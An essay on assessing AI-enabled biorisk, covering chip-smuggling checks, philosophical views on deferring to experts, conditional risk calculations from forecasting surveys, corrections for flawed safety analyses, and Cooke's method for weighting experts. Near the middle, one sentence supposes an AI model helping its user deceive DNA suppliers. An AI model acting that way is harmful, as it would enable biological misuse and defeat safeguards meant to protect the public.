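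Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News (*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Newsweek (*Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026) reported that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

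The later statement is better evidence than the earlier one because it goes against Nvidia's interest in selling chips abroad. But it may add little if Huang was only accepting what investigators had already shown, and it doesn't establish how many chips smugglers have moved.

Lawmakers did not need to understand chip design to question Nvidia's 2025 statement. A complete system is too heavy to smuggle in a backpack but not on a cargo ship, and smugglers can also deal in smaller machines. In the same month, O'Gara and colleagues cited evidence of large-scale diversion that other researchers had published in 2023. "No evidence" might have meant that Nvidia had looked and found nothing, or that it could not know where its chips went after a sale. A senator could have asked which it meant and requested the records of any searches.

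The critics' figures needed checking too. CSIS reports an estimate that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips had reached China "through gray markets" since October 2022. But Nvidia designed downgraded chips such as the H20 to sell to China legally. The estimate may have mixed legal sales with smuggling, so a lawmaker who used it to refute Huang could have replaced one unreliable claim with another.

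A random check would have been more informative than either side's testimony. Officials could have picked 300 chips at random from the records of sales to countries that smugglers were likely to use, and asked the owners to show them. If 1% of the chips in those records had gone missing, the officials would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Some would have been missing for innocent reasons, such as a resale, and the work would have required staff abroad, which CSIS says the responsible agency lacks. But the check relies on counting and serial numbers, so it doesn't depend on the security of a private key.

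Lawmakers could also have compared cost estimates for location checks. CSIS estimates that a network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. A study that Ansari cites puts the whole system, with several dozen servers, at under $1 million over several years. At CSIS's price, 40 servers would cost $1 million every year, so the estimates differ in the cost per server as well as the number of servers. The difference hardly matters, however, since even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

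Lawmakers could not have checked for themselves whether an owner can extract the key. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, lead an independent review before Congress requires anything, so that policy doesn't rest on "vendor assurances". The reviewers would need to assume that the owner is the attacker and has the chip on a laboratory bench. If they used the cloud industry's threat model, a chip could pass the review and still be useless for catching smugglers.

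## How far to defer, and how to combine several disciplines

Suppose independent reviewers estimate a 5% chance that a smuggler could extract the key from a chip. Lawmakers who cannot check the work could either adopt that figure or combine it with what they already know, such as how much a foreign government would spend on the attempt. Philosophers disagree about which response is rational, and the answer affects how an assessor should combine several experts' estimates.

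### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends replacement. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The person still has those other reasons but no longer uses them to decide the question. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing their hurry against the risk of a fine.

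The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose a virologist answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about viruses correctly, an assessor answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions in every 100, and the virologist will be right on 36 of those. An assessor who always sides with the virologist gets 90% right, while one who overrules the virologist in a third of the disagreements, chosen by hunches no better than chance, gets 80%.

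Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this is an argument for following the expert, not for setting one's own reasons aside. An assessor who kept those reasons but always gave the virologist's opinion more weight would also get 90%. An assessor who overruled the virologist only when they knew the virologist was wrong could do better, and three such exceptions in 100 questions would raise the score to 93%.

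Lackey also objects that replacement makes it hard to reject an absurd claim. Zagzebski says that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by comparing it with other things they know, which Lackey points out is just weighing. Replacement also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and it leaves people badly off if they later lose faith in an authority, because they will have stopped collecting their own evidence.

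Lackey would treat every expert as an advisor and weigh their testimony with the other evidence, much as jurors do with expert witnesses. An advisor must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results and tells him, on a colleague's word alone, that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but she cannot explain it or respond if he challenges it.

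Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a more careful kind of replacement, which he developed with Jan Constantin. An expert has usually considered everything the layperson knows about the subject, and has done so more skilfully. If the layperson then adds the same evidence to the expert's verdict, the result will differ from the verdict, and the change will probably be for the worse. This applies only if the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

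- The layperson has relevant evidence that the expert has not considered.
- The expert is relying on reasons from outside the expert's own field.
- The evidence allows more than one equally rational answer.

### An assessor who knows something the expert doesn't

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company has tested an unreleased model and found it very good at diagnosing problems from photographs of cell cultures. A virologist who hasn't heard of this model thinks a novice with AI would have a 5% chance of completing the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

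On Zagzebski's view, the evaluator must either adopt the virologist's 5% estimate or decide that the virologist is not an authority on this question. The first option ignores the new model, and the second ignores what the virologist knows about laboratories. Lackey would have the evaluator use both the model and the virologist's knowledge. Grundmann reaches the same conclusion on different grounds, arguing that an expert's verdict does not replace evidence the expert has never considered.

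The two views still differ about evidence that the expert has considered. Suppose the virologist initially gave a 50% chance that current models substantially help novices in a laboratory, then lowered it to 33% after reading about the trial. The trial halved the virologist's odds, from 1:1 to 1:2. If the evaluator hears "33%" and halves the odds again because of the same trial, they become 1:4, or 20%. Grundmann's rule prevents this double counting. A careful evaluator who weighs the evidence can also avoid it by recognising that the virologist has already used the trial, but this is easy to miss when experts give a number without listing their evidence.

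AI risk assessment will often fail to meet Grundmann's conditions. Experts in one field regularly lack information from another, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude, which suggests that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. Grundmann also accepts that weak evidence of someone's expertise justifies only partial replacement. Weighing therefore seems the better default. Replacement suits settled facts within a single field, such as how quickly a common type of cell divides. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a similar mixed policy, in which experts serve as authorities in some circumstances and as advisors in others.

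*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further objection to replacement, that it leaves people vulnerable to experts who would exploit them. Hexsel replies that a suitably limited version avoids this problem.

Assessors who use language models as additional estimators, as Murray and colleagues do, face the same choice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues for weighing and lists four reasons to withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system: the question lies outside the system's validated area, the system has shown bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange worries that people will assume a successful system has taken their evidence into account. An assessor can at least give the model that evidence and see whether its estimate changes.

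### The formulas for deference

"Give it some weight" is not enough for somebody who has to put a number in a model. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a simple case, a person who defers completely to a weather forecaster. If the forecaster thinks rain is 60% likely, so does the listener. For any claim A in the expert's field,

P(A | expert's credence in A is x) = x

where P is the listener's probability, a credence is a degree of confidence, and the vertical bar means "given that".

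A person who follows this formula defers both to the expert's information and to the expert's judgment in forming opinions from it. Either can be deficient. A drunk forecaster may draw silly conclusions from excellent data, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know that the listener has been seeding the clouds to make it rain.

In the cloud-seeding case, the forecaster might put the chance of rain at 5%. The listener should not adopt that figure, but can still make use of the forecaster's judgment by asking what the forecaster would think after learning about the seeding. Elga calls somebody whom a listener treats in this way a guru, and writes the rule as follows:

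P(A | expert has probabilities E) = E(A | X)

Here X is the relevant information that the listener has and the expert lacks, and E(A | X) is the probability the expert gives to A assuming X is true. If the listener has no such information, the formula reduces to the simple one.

Elga compares the change to the philosopher Ned Hall's 1994 revision of a principle about objective chance. Under the older principle, people's confidence in an event should match its chance. Hall revised this to the event's chance given certain further information. With both changes, people defer to a conditional probability to keep information that the unconditional one leaves out.

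Disciplines need this refinement because each almost always lacks something that another knows. The evaluator with the unreleased model could ask the virologist, "How likely would a novice be to succeed with an assistant that correctly diagnosed nine out of ten photographs?" If the virologist says 15%, the evaluator should use 15% instead of 5%. The virologist cannot simply adopt the evaluator's opinion either, because an evaluator impressed by the model's scores might expect most novices to succeed without ever having considered how often beginners contaminate their cultures.

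An evaluator who may not reveal the model's abilities can still ask the question about four or five possible assistants, only one of which resembles the real one, and use the answer about that one.

An expert who can offer only a number cannot answer such a question, which is a practical reason to prefer Lackey's advisors. Even a good advisor may have to guess, however. The virologist may never have watched a novice use such an assistant, so the 15% estimate deserves less trust than one about ordinary students.

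Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, the listener should conclude that the forecaster was crazy, even though the formula requires believing the forecast. People should also not be certain that they can choose good advisors. The formula is therefore a starting point, and an assessor who doubts the virologist should move only part of the way from their own estimate towards 15%.

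According to *Deference done better*, the simple formula also becomes inconsistent when an expert is not certain of deserving deference, and the most popular repairs let people "defer" to somebody they regard as an anti-expert. The paper proposes instead that people defer to an expert if they would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than their own. An official applying this test might gladly use a virologist's probabilities to decide which laboratory materials need a licence, but not to predict when the next AI model will arrive.

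Roussos (2020) argues in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that the usual models of deference work poorly for people who fall short of ideal rationality. These models assume that people have prior probabilities from which deference follows automatically, but a real assessor has not decided in advance how to respond to everything a virologist might say.

### Two experts on the same question

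When two experts give different numbers, most people take the average. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that this conflicts with complete deference to each of them. The blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* sets out the three rules that a listener might want to follow, where the forecasters A and B give probabilities x and y for rain:

- P(rain | A says x) = x
- P(rain | B says y) = y
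- P(rain | A says x and B says y) = (x + y) ÷ 2

Suppose neither forecaster ever goes above 90%. When A says 90%, B says 90% or less, so the average is below 90% whenever they differ. But the first rule requires the listener's probability to be exactly 90% when A says 90%, whatever B turns out to say. This is possible only if B always says 90% when A does and, by the same reasoning, A always says 90% when B does. The same argument then applies to the next-highest forecast, and so on down, so the listener can follow all three rules only if certain that the forecasters will agree.

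Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to a larger class of methods for combining opinions. They also consider ways around it, such as trusting the experts imperfectly or using a method that can give an answer outside the range of the two forecasts. They find it odd that, under Gallow's conditions, whether a listener can trust one expert depends on features of the other.

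A combined estimate outside the range of the experts' own estimates is often sensible. Suppose an assessor thinks a claim is 50% likely, and two experts each conclude that it is 80% likely. If their evidence is entirely separate, Goldman's method of multiplying the odds gives 94%. If both used the same evidence, 80% is right. Averaging the two experts' estimates gives 80% in both cases, so it doesn't account for whether their evidence overlaps.

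A virologist and a machine-learning researcher should seldom be averaged at all, because each is guessing about half of the question.

### Letting each field answer its own part

An assessor can divide a question so that each field answers only the part it knows about. For a possible AI capability and a possible epidemic,

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic | capability) × P(capability) + P(epidemic | no capability) × P(no capability)

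Machine-learning evaluators estimate the chance of the capability, and biologists and biosecurity specialists estimate the chance of an epidemic with and without it. Neither group has to make judgments outside its field, but somebody must define the capability precisely enough that both groups mean the same thing by it.

The best-known figures for such a calculation come from the survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters compared earlier with Righetti's model. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. They were then asked for the chance if AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology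 Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

Suppose that, before anyone ran this comparison, AI evaluators had put the chance of such a result at 70%. The assessor would calculate

0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 0.3% = 1.05% + 0.09% = 1.14%

This is nearly four times the experts' own estimate, and the whole difference comes from replacing their opinion about AI with the evaluators'.

The calculation is slightly wrong, however. It treats 0.3% as the risk without the capability, but 0.3% was the experts' overall forecast, which already included some chance that AI would gain the capability. The risk without it must therefore be between zero and 0.3%, so the correct total is between 1.05% and 1.14%. For example, if the experts gave the capability a 10% chance, the risk without it would be about 0.17% and the total would be 1.10%.

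The two medians also roughly indicate how likely the experts thought the AI capability was. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability cannot consistently think the capability is more than 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians come from different people and need not be consistent in this way, but the 20% limit fits what the experts told Williams and colleagues directly.

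### When the capability arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts surveyed expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

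The experts were well qualified in biology. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and the rest in one or the other. But the timing of AI progress belongs to a different field. The experts' mistake is a good reason to split the question between disciplines, though it doesn't prove that machine-learning researchers would have done better. Most of the superforecasters were also wrong, and Williams and colleagues did not survey a separate group of AI evaluators.

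Once the capability exists, its probability is 100%, and the formula gives 1.5%. An assessor should hesitate to use that figure, because the experts were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected. Their 1.5% may have reflected other advances they assumed would come with the capability. The condition was also a test score, so the experts had to guess how much a high score would help somebody in a laboratory.

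A later survey gives another reason for caution. After August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. The question covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. This was not the same group of forecasters, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, if most specialists believed that this score raised the risk to 1.5%, the later median should have been higher.

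The later survey also used a condition closer to the harm. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, their median forecast rose to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the real result of the 2025 trial, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A trial result is a better place to divide the question than a test score, because the biologists no longer have to guess how well advice translates into laboratory work.

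### How a conditional figure loses its condition

The 1.5% is easy to misquote because it is conditional. It is the annual risk that experts said they would expect in a situation that most of them thought was years away. A headline saying that experts put the annual risk at 1.5% would leave out that condition. After o3's result, a reporter might write that AI had increased the risk fivefold, but nobody had measured an increase.

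Even careful summaries can be misread. The institute's own summary has the heading "Experts expect near-term LLM capabilities to increase risk", but most of the experts did not expect those capabilities in the near term. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the rise to 1.5%, followed by the forecast of 0.4% with safeguards. The 0.4% comes from a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus and the risk without safeguards was 1.25%. A reader of the abstract would naturally conclude that safeguards reduce 1.5% to 0.4%.

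The distinction matters when an assessor adds a third field. Suppose AI reaches the second scenario, and policy specialists give a 25% chance that both companies will protect their models against misuse and governments will require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The risk is then 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.75 × 1.25%, or about 1.04%. An assessor who mistakenly used 1.5% instead of 1.25% would get 1.23%. Assessors can avoid this mistake by copying the whole condition along with each number.

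### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated its probability on the assumption that the report contains no serious mistake. Readers who want the actual probability must allow for the chance of a mistake:

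P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a company's analysis concludes that a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. An outsider thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, and the sound case adds almost one in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, most of which comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed.

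The table shows how much the correction depends on the size of the original estimate. The first row is an example from Ord and colleagues, and the inputs in the other rows are illustrative.

| Stated risk | Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 101 in a million |
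| 0.15% (Righetti's baseline) | 10% | 1% | 0.24% |
| 1.14% (the calculation above) | 10% | 1% | 1.13% |

The correction hardly affects an estimate of about 1%, but it can be far larger than a very small estimate. It would therefore matter a lot if AI companies began to claim safety levels like aviation's one in a billion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts, using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. But even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were only one in a billion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the resulting risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge who cannot follow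 the physics can still see that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

When a risk estimate is close to zero, uncertainty about the analysis raises it, because almost any alternative is higher. The reverse holds for estimates close to 100%. Ord and colleagues do agree with the objection that, in general, a mistake could just as easily have made the risk look too high as too low.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't help an AI company whose model gives advice about viruses, because such advice could plausibly cause harm.

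They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. A stated risk of one in a billion would still become about one in ten million, because of the 10% chance that they are right.

### Where the inputs could come from

The chance of a flaw is the easier input to estimate. Ord and colleagues start with retracted scientific papers. Journals retracted only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one group of researchers estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even this range is a lower bound on the rate of serious mistakes, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

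Simple calculations go wrong more often than people might expect. Studies of hospitals imply that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are only a loose guide, because they all predate 2009 and most AI risk assessments come from companies and institutes rather than journals. But they suggest that a 0.1% chance of error is optimistic for a long analysis that few people have checked.

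An assessor can also estimate the chance of a flaw piece by piece. Ord and colleagues divide an analysis into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

"Adequate" means close enough to the truth for the purpose. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

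For Righetti's estimate, a terrorism specialist might judge whether it is reasonable to treat attacks as separate attempts by individuals, a virologist might judge whether the six parameters omit an important step, and a statistician might check the arithmetic. If they were 99%, 90% and 98% confident that their parts were right, the analysis would have an 87% chance of being sound. The inconsistent figures for operational success are a reason not to set the statistician's figure much higher.

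Long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable to error. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

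The risk if the analysis is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knew it for the Large Hadron Collider. A reasonable substitute is an estimate that doesn't depend on the analysis. For Righetti's 0.15%, one candidate is the survey median of 0.3%, since the people surveyed had not read Righetti's draft. The median is not perfectly independent, because Righetti helped run the survey. It also covers a different size of epidemic, and it may be too low, because learning that an analysis has a serious flaw is a reason to worry more.

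Ord and colleagues suggest that, without knowing this number, we can still calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, which could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Anyone who wanted to go ahead would then need a reason to think it was that low.

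A government could put the same question to an AI company. Suppose the company calculates a one-in-a-million risk per year that its model will lead to an epidemic, the government's limit is one in 100,000, and outside reviewers see a 1% chance that the company's argument is flawed. To stay within the limit, the annual risk if the argument is flawed must be below about 0.09%. The experts surveyed in 2025 estimated that the annual risk would rise by 1.2 percentage points if AI matched the virologists. If the increase would be that large when the argument is flawed, the total risk would be about 12 in 100,000, well over the limit.

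Reducing the chance of a flaw from 1% to the required 0.075% by rechecking one argument would be difficult for the company. Adding a second argument may be easier. The 2008 analysis of the collider combined several, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any which survived could not shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI company might argue first that its model cannot give useful help with a virus, and then that DNA suppliers would refuse the necessary orders. If the first argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the second could have a 7.5% chance and the company would still meet the limit. The calculation holds only if the two arguments would fail for unrelated reasons, and a model that helped its user deceive the suppliers would make both arguments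 wrong.

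## Testing experts on questions with known answers

An assessor can split a question between disciplines and allow for mistakes in the analysis, but experts still have to supply the probabilities. Organisers can test how well experts do this by asking seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will, and scoring the replies before using the experts' other estimates. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, list 49 studies since 2006, including one on terrorism and one on how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents.

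### From ten answers to a weight

For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose a virologist is asked how many of 100 students will pass a laboratory course, and answers 10, 25 and 60. The virologist sees a 5% chance that fewer than 10 will pass, an even chance that fewer than 25 will, and a 5% chance that more than 60 will. The three figures mark out four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the four ranges in roughly those proportions.

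The calibration score measures how well they do:

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

calibration score = probability that chance alone would give a well-calibrated expert a D at least this large

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the probability of range k, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in that range, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty range adds nothing to the sum. D is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. Analysts convert D into a probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

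Take an expert whose ten true values fall 4, 2, 2, 2 across the ranges:

D = 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 15.7

A well-calibrated expert would perform this badly only about 13 times in 10,000, so the score is 0.0013. The table compares this expert with others.

| True values in each range | D | Calibration score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | The best possible result with ten questions |
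| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 | One true value fell outside the expert's 90% range |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | None did, so the ranges may be slightly too wide |
| 4, 2, 2, 2 | 15.7 | 0.0013 | Six did, so the expert is badly overconfident |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.0012 | None did, but every middle estimate was too low |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information:

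information score = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ), averaged over the questions

Here rₖ is the share of the whole scale that range k takes up. The scale usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended if necessary to include the true value, plus 10% at each end. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples on a scale from 0 to 100. Percentile values of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2, while values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

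An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the expert with 4, 2, 2, 2 has an information score of 1.2 and the one with 1, 4, 5, 0 has 0.55. The products are about 0.0016 and 0.38, so the first expert, who is overconfident, gets 0.4% of the weight. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

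Analysts then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. They often choose the cut-off that gives this average the best score on the seed questions, which can leave only one or two experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine specialists answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from less than one in 100 million to 0.45, and seven got no weight. The weighted average scored 0.93 for calibration, while an equally weighted average scored 0.04. Both averages gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

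Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges, except that one expert's middle estimate is exactly right on four questions. Because of how the method counts ties, that expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83.

When there are few questions, the score may also reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether it encourages experts to answer each question honestly. An expert who expects all ten true values to fall inside their 90% ranges could raise their score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately getting one question wrong, if the other nine true values fell as in the table.

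### Choosing the questions

Seed questions should resemble the questions the experts are being consulted on. Ideally, according to Hanea and Nane, they are predictions on the same subject whose answers will soon be known. For example, if the organisers want to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, they can ask about figures in an official report due next month. Failing that, they can use unpublished figures for past years, or questions from a neighbouring subject. When the subject was a parasite that had just spread to a new species of oyster, organisers asked about related pairs of parasites and oysters.

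General-knowledge questions are a poor test of experts. Colson and Cooke say that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that their answers to such questions don't predict how they will do in their own field. Expertise does show on technical questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institute in which teachers scored higher than students on both calibration and information.

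Asking experts to rate their colleagues does not seem to be an adequate substitute for testing them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance on the questions. This weakens the case for relying on colleagues' ratings, one of Goldman's signs of a trustworthy expert, at least for identifying who gives good probabilities.

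A question about AI and biological weapons needs seed questions from more than one field. A virologist could predict how many students in a current course will keep their cells alive, and an AI evaluator could predict the next model's score on an unpublished test. Hanea and Nane suggest either a balanced set of questions or a separate panel for each field, and say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects. Separate panels seem safer for AI risk, because accurate predictions about cell cultures are no reason to give someone's judgment weight on a question about chatbots.

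One version of the model handles this problem fairly well within a single panel by calculating the information score separately for each question. A virologist who admits uncertainty by giving wide ranges on a question about AI gets less weight there and more on the questions about cells. But this relies on people recognizing the limits of their knowledge. An epistemic trespasser who gives narrow ranges on questions in somebody else's field would wrongly gain weight there, unless their answers to the seed questions had already revealed their overconfidence.

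### Whether the weights work on other questions

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the researchers scored both methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test would use the questions the experts were recruited to answer, but organisers rarely learn those answers. Colson and Cooke say that later observations were available for only two of the 45 studies.

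Researchers usually solve this by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to pick eight for setting the weights and two for testing, and researchers average the results over all 45. In this test, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, and in 42 of the 49 that Cooke and colleagues examined a year later.

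If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, a result as lopsided as 42 out of 49 would happen about once in five million tries. The studies aren't fully independent, since six of them concern grants to enrol children in health insurance, but this is still good evidence of a real difference on Cooke's measure. The practical value of that difference is less clear. On the test questions, the equally weighted combinations had the better average calibration score (0.54 against 0.43), but Cooke's weights produced narrower ranges, which more than made up for this in the combined score. A government that mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

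Cooke and colleagues also found that a simple average of the experts' medians (their middle estimates) had errors about 1.58 times as large as those of the best weighted method. But more than half of that improvement came from combining whole probability distributions, which organisers can also do with equal weights. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider almost impossible.

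Cooke and colleagues' second argument for weighting comes from shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, when luck would predict two or three. So experts do differ in lasting ways. This doesn't refute equal weighting, though Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does, because equal weights can still be the sensible choice if ten questions are too few to tell which experts are better.

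The best-known objection to the method is that it tests experts on too few questions to measure their calibration reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Most panels look for larger differences, but ten questions are still few. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that Bolger and Rowe did not use the extensive performance data that were already public. Those data support the method on average, but a particular panel can still pick the wrong expert.

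The newest criticism concerns seed questions that are too similar. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the formula treats each question as separate evidence. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose worldwide that year for a reason nobody foresaw, all eight true values could be higher than expected. An expert who was wrong only about that rise might then look like the one in the last row of the table above. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

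Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the figure depends on how one models the links between the questions. All 15 experts who answered every question had originally scored below 0.001, and the model gave 98% of the weight to one of them. After the correction, that expert came close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the rest stayed well below it. The panel still looks poorly calibrated, but the evidence for this is weaker than the original scores suggested. Anyone who borrows an estimate of how often terrorists will attack should therefore check how varied the test questions were.

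Calleo also tested the weights on new simulated questions, where the truth is known. Weights that kept every expert reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The optimised weights did worse here than in the tests by Cooke and colleagues, partly because Calleo measured error differently. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tried the method on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef and similarly found that weighting can help, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance.

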